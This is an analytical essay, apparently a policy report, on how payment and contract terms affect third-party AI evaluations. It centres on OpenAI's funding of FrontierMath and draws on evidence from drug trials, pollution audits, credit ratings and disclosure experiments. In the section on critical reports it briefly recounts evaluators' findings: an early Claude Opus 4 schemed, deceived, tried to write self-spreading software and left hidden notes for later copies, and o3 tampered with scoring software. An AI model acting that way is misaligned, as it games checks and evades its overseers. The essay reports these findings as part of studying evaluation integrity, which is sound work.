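In April, Epoch AI published a score well under half the one OpenAI had advertised, as its contract allowed. OpenAI had by then commissioned further, harder problems, so Epoch AI had a client to lose. This is some of the best evidence in the case that a payer doesn't always get the result it wants. The January criticism may have helped, because an evaluator whose independence people are already questioning has a strong reason to demonstrate it.

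### What the holdout problems show

A holdout set can show whether a developer has trained on the answers it holds. If it has, its models should do better on the problems it has solutions to than on the holdout problems, whose solutions it lacks.

By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, the benchmark had two parts. Tiers 1 to 3 contained the original problems, of which 290 were private, and OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of those. Tier 4 contained 50 further, very hard problems, of which 48 were private, and OpenAI had 28 of those with their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the questions but not the solutions for the other 53 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and neither for the other 20 in Tier 4. Those 20 are the stricter test, since a developer that has a question can hire a mathematician to answer it.

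In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others. Memorising the solutions could produce such a gap, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 problems held out, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The holdout set would detect a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily miss one that had memorised a few.

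The pattern reverses in Tier 4. The table combines these results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| OpenAI model | Solved, of the 28 problems OpenAI holds | Solved, of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (at least once in two runs) | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 | 11 |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which would be surprising if OpenAI had trained them on the rest. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because all three models faced the same 48 problems and the held-out ones may be easier. Comparing other developers' scores on the two sets of problems would help to show whether they are. If models whose developers had seen none of the problems favoured the held-out ones by an even larger margin, OpenAI's access might have given it some advantage.

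These are also later models, so their scores can't show what OpenAI did with o3 in 2024. A holdout set wouldn't detect every use of the problems, either. A team could run dozens of experimental models on the problems it has and keep whichever training method scored best. If that method improved the model's mathematics, the model would do better on the held-out problems too, and its score would be accurate. But rivals without the problems couldn't choose between methods this way.

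### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%.

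It was much too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores across the board but left model rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

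So the benchmark's biggest defect had little to do with who paid for it, and full disclosure of OpenAI's funding in 2024 would not have revealed it. But the terms may have made the errors harder to find. Epoch AI had published only 12 problems and could not share the rest without OpenAI's permission. Apart from Epoch AI and the mathematicians who wrote the problems, only OpenAI had most of the answers. Keeping a test private helps prevent models from being trained on it, but it also means that outside mathematicians can't check it for mistakes.

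OpenAI also paid for some of the checking. Epoch AI lists it as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, without describing the work. A company whose models take the test has a legitimate interest in a correct answer key, and better problems help everyone. The risk is that auditors will look hardest for errors that lower the client's score. If they start with problems on which one company's model disagrees with the key, they will find the cases in which that model was right, but may miss those in which another company's model was. The stable rankings suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, but Epoch AI could help readers judge by explaining how the auditors chose which problems to examine and whether OpenAI saw any held-out solutions.

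### Would knowing have changed anyone's mind?

A careful reader in November 2024 did not know who the sponsor was, how much it had paid, who owned the problems, who could see the answers, or what the sponsor had promised. Some of these facts mattered much more than others.

Knowing that OpenAI was the sponsor would hardly have changed what readers thought of the scores published that month. OpenAI's models had scored about 2%, as badly as everyone else's, so there was little reason to suspect that its funding had raised their scores. Disclosing the sponsor would have been useful mainly because people would have asked whether OpenAI had the answers.

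The secrecy mattered much more to the mathematicians. Some might have declined to help a developer improve its models, and others might have asked for more money than they would accept from a nonprofit. The secrecy harmed them by keeping them from making these choices, which they could have made under the same contract if they had been given an honest explanation. Epoch AI could have told them most of it without breaking the contract.

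Epoch AI has never published how much OpenAI paid. One commenter on LessWrong guessed from Epoch AI's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build. If OpenAI's fee was in that range, and the donations Epoch AI lists for 2024 were its only other income, OpenAI provided between 9% and 32% of Epoch AI's income that year. The auditors' 15% limit falls between those two figures, so the exact sum would matter for judging Epoch AI's financial dependence, but not for judging whether o3 could do the mathematics.

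Epoch AI's later evaluation of xAI's Grok 4, in July 2025, shows how much readers can learn when the fee isn't disclosed. Epoch AI said that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, that it had signed no confidentiality agreement, and that it publishes all results regardless of performance. It also explained that it had limited the length of Grok 4's responses on xAI's advice, and that technical failures had affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. Grok 4 scored 2% on that tier. Readers can therefore see what xAI's money might have influenced and that it didn't produce a good score.

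Ownership matters less than access, because a client can own a set of problems without ever seeing the solutions, as with the original holdout set. Ownership mainly gave OpenAI control over who else could see the problems, which might help to hide more errors than most readers in 2024 would have guessed.

OpenAI's access to the answers is the fact that would have changed a careful reader's judgement, especially in December. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. A model that could solve 18 of them (10%) unaided would need to have learned only 27 answers in training to reach the same score. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reader who knew that OpenAI had the answers would have waited for a test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI revealed OpenAI's involvement on the day of the announcement but didn't disclose its access to the answers until about a month later,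 in January.

Knowing about the verbal promise would have helped readers a little, because a company that breaks a promise risks exposure by its own staff. Written terms would have added a legal penalty. But outsiders can't watch a training run, and researchers can train on a problem by accident if a copy ends up in a large collection of text. The promise also covered only training, so it didn't rule out using the problems to choose between experimental models. McAleese's statement went further by denying that the data had guided the work in any way, but it is still the developer's word about itself. A holdout set helps readers more than either assurance, because they can compare the model's scores on problems the developer had with its scores on problems it had not seen.

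Secrecy and the terms of the contract did different harm, which is easier to see if we imagine changing one without the other. If Epoch AI had published the whole contract in November 2024, the mathematicians could have chosen freely whether to contribute, and readers would have treated the o3 score with caution. OpenAI would still have had a private copy of a test its rivals could not study. If OpenAI had stayed anonymous but never received the answers, the mathematicians would still have had a grievance, though the o3 score would have been far more convincing.

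Epoch AI's disclosure has since removed much of the secrecy, but access remains unequal. Epoch AI still states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, selling access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. According to its *FrontierMath* page on the project, it will grant access uniformly and give no one exclusive access. OpenAI helped pay for a verifier in 2026, and under those terms a rival can buy the same access.

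The clause requiring OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could name it was both a term of the funding and a cause of its secrecy. For about six weeks FrontierMath gained a reputation as a test no company could have prepared for, and OpenAI gave permission just as it had a record score to announce. The timing may have been a coincidence or the result of slow legal review. But a sponsor with that right can choose when readers learn of its involvement, and it has little reason to choose an inconvenient time.

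## Whether the payer changes the findings: evidence from medicine, auditing and AI

Epoch AI published a poor score for a company that was still its client, but one example doesn't show how payment usually affects findings. That requires comparing many findings on similar questions, some paid for by a party with a stake in the result and some not. Very few such comparisons exist for AI. Researchers in medicine, pollution control and finance have made them for years, and their results are the best guide we have, although each field differs from AI evaluation in important ways.

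### Drug companies and their trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. The standard reference on whether this affects the results is the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

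The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the product (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate in quality for the first figure and low for the second. If half of the independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would, and more than a third would not.

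Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the sponsored studies and the others on most standard measures of quality, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. But the sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received the real treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the usual quality checks don't detect.

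A company can run an excellent trial and still favor its drug by comparing it with a weak rival or measuring the outcome most likely to improve. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. But part of the gap might not come from bias, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. The review can't rule this out, since sponsors weren't assigned to trials at random.

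Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Better drugs wouldn't explain this, because a company with a better drug would have good results and conclusions to match. A company that wanted to make the best of mediocre results would produce this pattern.

Two of these lessons apply quite well to AI. First, careful methods don't show that the evaluator asked the right question. METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, for example, was thorough but did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model. Second, readers should give more weight to an evaluation's results than to any summary of them, especially one in the developer's own system card.

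The size of the effect in medicine is harder to apply to AI. A drug company usually wants its trial to detect a benefit. An AI developer that pays for a test of dangerous capabilities usually hopes the evaluator will detect nothing, and an evaluator can find nothing by not trying very hard. Such a test is therefore more like a study of a drug's side effects than a study of whether the drug works. The medical evidence is weakest on side effects, where the review by Lundh and colleagues had only four papers. Those papers gave a ratio of 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is consistent with sponsors making drugs look much safer and also with sponsors making no difference.

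Nobody has measured how much payment increases the number of favourable reports on AI models, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 300 of them flawed, an evaluator free to publish gave 690 favourable reports, of which 8.7% were wrong. If payment alone multiplied the number of favourable reports by 1.27, there would be 876. Only 700 models are sound, so at least 176 of those reports, or 20%, would describe flawed models.

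### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of the payment system from any tendency of sponsors to choose better products. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit,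 but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them on a new system with several changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
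- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

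Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks on a sample of plants still on the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

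Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. A few plants on the old system had extremely high readings that inflated this estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

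Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants on the new system than at the plants that chose and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This suggests that an AI evaluator's good reputation is not an adequate substitute for good terms, because an evaluator that is scrupulous under one contract may be less so under another.

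The experiment does not show that changing the payer is enough. The researchers introduced the changes together because the sample was too small to test each one and because they expected some to fail alone. For example, if the money came from a central pool but plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. The accuracy bonus probably had its own effect, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began, but the researchers caution that this evidence isn't experimental.

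The 29% is also a poor guide to how often AI evaluators mislead. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that plants were legally required to buy and that few people outside the regulator's office used. AI evaluators generally publish under their own names for specialists who look for mistakes. But the plants had to be audited every year, whereas an AI developer that expects bad results can usually decline to commission an evaluation.

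Second measurements would be harder to arrange for AI. The colleges could use the same equipment at the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. The equivalent bodies for AI would set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe them as still at an early stage in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Two teams could run the same scored test on an unreleased model and compare their answers if the developer gave both access. It is less clear how a second team would check a three-week investigation.

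A weak version of these checks may already exist for AI, though. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients in that group. These auditors had learned that their work might be checked. Releasing a model has a similar effect on benchmark scores, because anyone can then rerun the test. It has much less effect on claims about internal models or monitoring systems, which outsiders never get to test.

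### When borrowers began paying for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

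In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference vanished. A general improvement in the economy or in companies' finances can't explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

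The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a whole category. That saved the typical issuer around 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A shift this modest would have been almost impossible to notice in any single rating.

In the published version of their study, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that would bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. These findings are the best reasons in this literature to consider the amount of a payment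 as well as its existence. If the effect grows with the money at stake, an evaluator's financial dependence on a developer should affect how much a reader discounts its report.

Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, however. A company that pays an agency under contract may also tell it more, and there is some evidence that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults after the change. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to the conflict of interest. The rise was concentrated where the conflict was greatest, which supports their explanation, but better information may have contributed.

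The same ambiguity will arise with embedded evaluators, who know much more about a developer's systems than outsiders do. If they reach more favourable conclusions than outsiders, they may be compromised, or they may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Researchers could eventually check the bond ratings against defaults, but AI has had few serious incidents so far against which to check evaluators' judgements, and many flaws may never come to light.

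Having investors pay for credit ratings doesn't remove the problem either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants acting as raters leaned towards the position of the investor who was paying them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who would scrutinise the rating. The findings are preliminary, but an AI evaluator funded by a rival's shareholders, or by donors who expect alarming reports, could be biased too.

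Ratings are judgements, so this evidence applies mainly to the parts of an AI evaluation that involve judgement. In a written assessment, someone has to decide whether evidence is "adequate" or a risk is "low", so an evaluator has plenty of room to be 20% of a category more lenient. That isn't possible when a program marks the answers, as with FrontierMath.

### Advisers who admit a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing who paid can fail to help readers correct for any slight bias in the findings, and can even make things worse. Their evidence came from an experiment with jars of coins, which Cain describes in detail in a dissertation of the same title.

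The participants were 147 students. Some were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who received an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for their estimators' accuracy too, but paid two other groups more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a bold note under the adviser's suggestion disclosed this arrangement to the estimator.

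The table gives the averages for each group. The jars actually held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the adviser suggested | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Value the adviser privately believed | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
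| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated by about $7 when their conflict was disclosed, compared with a little over $3 when it was hidden. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. They also suggest that an adviser may exaggerate on purpose, expecting the estimator to discount the advice.

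Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advisers' suggestions, but not by enough. The gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by about $2.50, while the suggestion rose by $4. Their guesses became less accurate, they earned less, and the advisers earned more, although the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The estimators who knew about the conflict were worse off even though their average guess, $18.14, was almost exactly right, because their individual guesses were more scattered. Nearly everyone in the experiment tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so some of the inflated advice happened to be close to the truth.

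Cain acknowledges this problem and describes a second experiment that avoids it. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four real houses near their university. Advisers and estimators stayed in the same pairs for four rounds and saw some of the actual prices along the way, so an adviser could lose an estimator's trust. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, whether or not the estimator knew how they were paid. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure of the conflict by hand suggested $255,000. Estimators who read the disclosure discounted the advice, but again by too little.

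Even a very specific warning may not help people ignore a number they have seen. Cain also reports a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

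Other researchers have found that disclosure works under some conditions. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of these studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it reduced bias when people could punish bad advisers. Sah found that it helped when advisers had a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

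Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it had plainly lied, and the feedback exposed them. In Church and Kuang's, the system automatically punished bad advisers once someone chose to impose a penalty. Real advisers are more often biased without meaning to be, and can always say that they made an honest judgement. Cain is defending his own research here, but which side is right in a given setting depends on whether people can find out that the advice was bad, and that can be checked.

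Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too found that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse, and they suggest the requirement may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. In AI, the developer usually chooses the evaluator and the readers who rely on the report have no say, so competition could just as easily reward leniency.

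Some AI evaluations resemble the experiments in which disclosure worked, because outsiders can rerun the test, as Epoch AI did with o3. Others resemble the coin jars. If an evaluator writes that a company's monitoring is probably adequate and it turns out not to be, the evaluator can say that reasonable people would have agreed at the time.

I don't expect the increase in exaggeration to carry over in full to AI evaluations, because the experimenters paid advisers for misleading people, and AI evaluators' contracts seldom include such a direct incentive.

 

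Readers of AI evaluations probably also discount too little, because they rarely get the feedback that would teach them how much to discount. Disclosure is still worth having because it lets specialists look harder at the right reports, and it may persuade some evaluators to refuse money so that they can say they took none. Cain warns that some will instead avoid meeting the technical conditions that require disclosure. For example, if the custom were to disclose only cash, an evaluator could take payment in computing credits.

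### What researchers have measured in AI

No AI study isolates the effect of funding on findings. The ideal study would randomly choose which evaluators a developer pays, have paid and unpaid evaluators assess the same models on otherwise identical terms, and compare their reports with what was later learned about the models. Nobody appears to have done this or anything close to it.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of AI papers grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. These papers had more influence, and increasingly cited one another rather than work without industry money. This can affect which ideas spread, but the paper compares citations, so it doesn't show whether the results favoured the funder.

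Studies of AI coding tools offer slightly more direct evidence, because companies that sell the tools have funded some of them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reviews this research and flags the conflicts of interest. It describes GitHub's controlled studies of its own tool, Copilot, as rigorous but advises readers to allow for the funding. In one of those studies, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with Copilot finished a task about 56% faster. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, found in a 2025 trial that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools.

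That difference could come from the design of the trials rather than from who paid for them. Peng and colleagues gave everyone the same small, self-contained programming job, while METR's participants worked on large projects they already knew very well. The trials also used different tools, two or more years apart. Both results could be right for their own settings. The numbers might have been much the same if GitHub and METR had paid for each other's trials, although a vendor has a reason to choose tasks that suit its tool. As in medicine, the funder would then influence the findings through the choice of question, while the methods would look sound.

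*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each published score as first-party, third-party or collaborative, and showing whether anyone else has reported a score for the same model on the same test. Researchers could use these labels to look for tests on which developers consistently report higher scores than outsiders. Epoch AI made a small comparison of this kind on GPQA, and its scores mostly matched the developers' own. However, the labels don't show who paid for an evaluation.

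The market simulation by Dave and colleagues includes a case study of what they call evaluator capture, in which an evaluator depends on revenue from the developers it evaluates and its results become less informative. The direction of the simulated effect differed between versions, and the researchers say that neither result is established on its own.

Dave and colleagues do point to a real case of selection. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. This serious distortion can arise without payment or a dishonest evaluator when a developer is free to test many variants and choose which results to show.

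### Critical reports, and the ones nobody can count

Evaluators who work with developers do report unfavorable findings. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's assessment of an early version of the model. Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often in tests designed to elicit such behavior. The model had tried to write self-spreading software and to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic attributed much of this behavior to a fault it had since fixed.

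A month earlier, METR had reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of its attempts at METR's tasks, sometimes by tampering with the software that scored or timed its work. METR also said it had tested the model for only a short time. Epoch AI's 2% score for Grok 4, from an evaluation xAI paid for, and METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk report belong on the same list.

These reports show that evaluators with something to lose will sometimes embarrass a developer, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of payment. METR takes no payment, so its report on o3 shows only that an evaluator may embarrass a developer at the risk of losing access. Apollo Research's assessment would be stronger evidence if we knew what, if anything, Anthropic paid for it.

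Some kinds of bad news are also easier for a developer to accept. Anthropic could publish Apollo Research's advice alongside the news that it had fixed the main problem, which made the company look careful. A report that a model cheats in clever ways is embarrassing, but it also shows customers that the model is capable. There are few public examples of an evaluator saying that a finished product was too dangerous to sell, either because finished products rarely are or because such reports aren't made public.

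The number of published critical reports doesn't show how many others developers blocked. Ten published reports could be all the critical reports written, or only a tenth of them if developers blocked another 90. Selective publication creates the same problem for any single favourable report, because readers can't tell what was withheld. The count also misses any findings that evaluators softened before the developer saw them.

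Companies must publicly register many of their medical trials before the trials begin, which partly addresses the problem of unreported results. Others can look up the trials that never reported a result and ask what happened to them. AI evaluations have no comparable register, so outsiders have no similar way to find the unreported ones.

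## What would have to be disclosed for outsiders to judge

A register of AI evaluations, like those for medical trials, would be of little use without rules on what each entry must contain. Several groups have proposed rules for reporting evaluations since 2025, and most of the proposals touch on money or contract terms. But they differ considerably in how much detail they call for, and almost none of the groups can force a developer to provide it.

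### What the existing standards cover

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, a standard for agreements between evaluators and developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. OpenAI already promises not to tie payment to results. Disclosing financial dependence would be a bigger change, because readers would learn whether an evaluator could afford to lose the client.

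No law requires anyone to follow AEF-1. The forum recommends it as a baseline for people drafting agreements, but the agreements are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell who uses it. They can at least check whether a published report discloses conflicts of interest.

Brundage and colleagues' own proposal goes further. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, founded a nonprofit institute that calls for independent safety audits, according to Fortune (2026). He and his colleagues want auditors to list their financial and advisory ties in public registers. They also want standard terms to replace individually negotiated contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. Details of an audit's scope could often stay private, but the public would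 learn who did the work, when, why and how.

Brundage and colleagues are less sure how much of an auditor's income should come from one client. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. They think AI auditors may need a higher limit because so few companies build the most advanced models. A higher limit would be practical, but an auditor that gets 25% of its income from one client is just as dependent in AI as in accounting.

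The paper's proposal isn't binding either. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI. These staff know the work well, and their employers stand to benefit from a bigger market for outside audits. The paper prints their affiliations on its first page, so readers can take this into account.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for the background readers need to interpret an evaluation. One of its headings, "integrity", covers how the evaluators got the job, who funded them and what incentives their pay created. To measure existing disclosure, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each between 0 (nothing) and 2 (comprehensive) under every heading. Integrity had the lowest average, at 0.15. Three reports, all by developers, scored 1, and the other 17 scored 0, including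 every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The scores measure openness rather than conduct. An evaluator could have earned a 2 by fully explaining a bad arrangement, and one with a good arrangement could have earned the same score with a single paragraph. The reports came out before the template, so a zero doesn't mean the evaluator ignored a rule. Of the 25 earlier papers on evaluation that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only 11 recommended reporting this information.

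*Evaluation Cards* describes a scheme whose online tool already covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. The tool gathers data that others have published and deliberately allows blank fields, because documentation that people must complete by hand has rarely caught on. This is realistic, but no tool can gather a fee or a contract clause that nobody has published. In the tool's data, 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. For those pairings, readers have no second party's result to compare, so it matters more who produced the one they have.

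The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report has less force than any of these, since it describes what the forum's member companies already do. They use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own claims, make the methods more robust or add expertise, so a member can decide that an assessment isn't appropriate and not commission one.

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule, though the rule covers access rather than money. Fortune reports that under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to let external evaluators test them free of charge. The Code is voluntary, but it is a blueprint for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is law. It calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. If every qualified evaluator could insist on free access, readers could stop seeing it as a favour, and a developer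 would find it harder to take away from a critic.

Some evaluators have written rules for themselves. Transluce has promised to list the access requests that OpenAI refuses during its pilot, and Epoch AI commits to disclosing research sponsorship. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, says it relies on philanthropic funding for its independence. On its page *We are committed to transparency*, it counts it as retaliation to penalise someone who reports, or says they intend to report, a breach of its policy. These rules bind only the evaluators that wrote them, but readers can often check whether they are followed. Once Transluce publishes its report, for example, anyone can check whether it lists the refused requests.

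Public bodies also leave some terms undisclosed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends that joint testing programmes write down the terms of access, including its duration and how participants renew it, and share them with all participants. When the framework's author applied this to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents, the public record included neither the duration nor the renewal terms.

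### A minimum record

The table lists nine entries, based on these standards and the contracts described earlier, that would let an outsider judge an evaluation. It also lists the people best placed to check each entry.

| Entry | What it lets a reader infer | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Payer, including anyone paying through a third party | Whether someone with a stake in the result funded it | Either party's accountant |
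| Sum, conditions on payment, and share of the evaluator's income | How much the evaluator would lose by displeasing the payer | The evaluator's accountant |
| Support in kind, such as computing credits or model access | Dependence that doesn't appear in the accounts | The developer's usage records |
| Who chose the question and the scope | Whether the report's silence on a subject means anything | Anyone who can see the contract |
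| Who owns and holds the test, answers and data | Whether the developer could have trained on the test, and whether anyone can recheck the work | Contract readers; a holdout set helps to test for training |
| Publication clause, word for word | What a missing report means | Anyone who can see the contract |
| Redactions | Whether the conclusions rest on evidence the reader can't see | The evaluator, and anyone with the full report |
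| Other ties, such as shares, past jobs and other business | Pressure that the fee doesn't reveal | Partly public records, otherwise only the people concerned |
| Other evaluations the developer commissioned, published or not | Whether this report is the best of several | The developer, or someone with access to its records |

The developer would have to fill in every line of a standard form, even if the answer was "none", so a blank line would be more suspicious than an omission from a system card. It should also open the entry when it hires the evaluator, before it knows the result.

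The entry on money should also mention any further work under discussion, such as the fuller assessment Transluce and OpenAI hope to carry out in 2027.

When an evaluator discloses the scope of its work, readers most need to know what it left out or wasn't allowed to examine. One sentence can be enough, as in METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments.

The entry on data should state who keeps the evidence after the evaluator leaves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists escrow with a neutral party as one option for an evaluator's notes. An outside expert could then re-examine the evidence without the evaluator having taken a copy.

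The record should quote the publication clause and the contract's definition of "confidential", because a summary can obscure whether the developer may only comment on a draft or must also approve it. Quoting contract terms is feasible, since OpenAI published excerpts from its testing agreements in 2025.

The evaluator should say what kind of information has been redacted and whether any conclusion depends on it, which METR's agreement with Anthropic already allows. A count of redactions alone wouldn't help much, because one deleted experiment matters more than ten deleted customer names.

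Other ties between the evaluator and the developer are the hardest item to disclose in full, because some are personal and nobody keeps a complete list. But large ones, such as Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, are easy to disclose.

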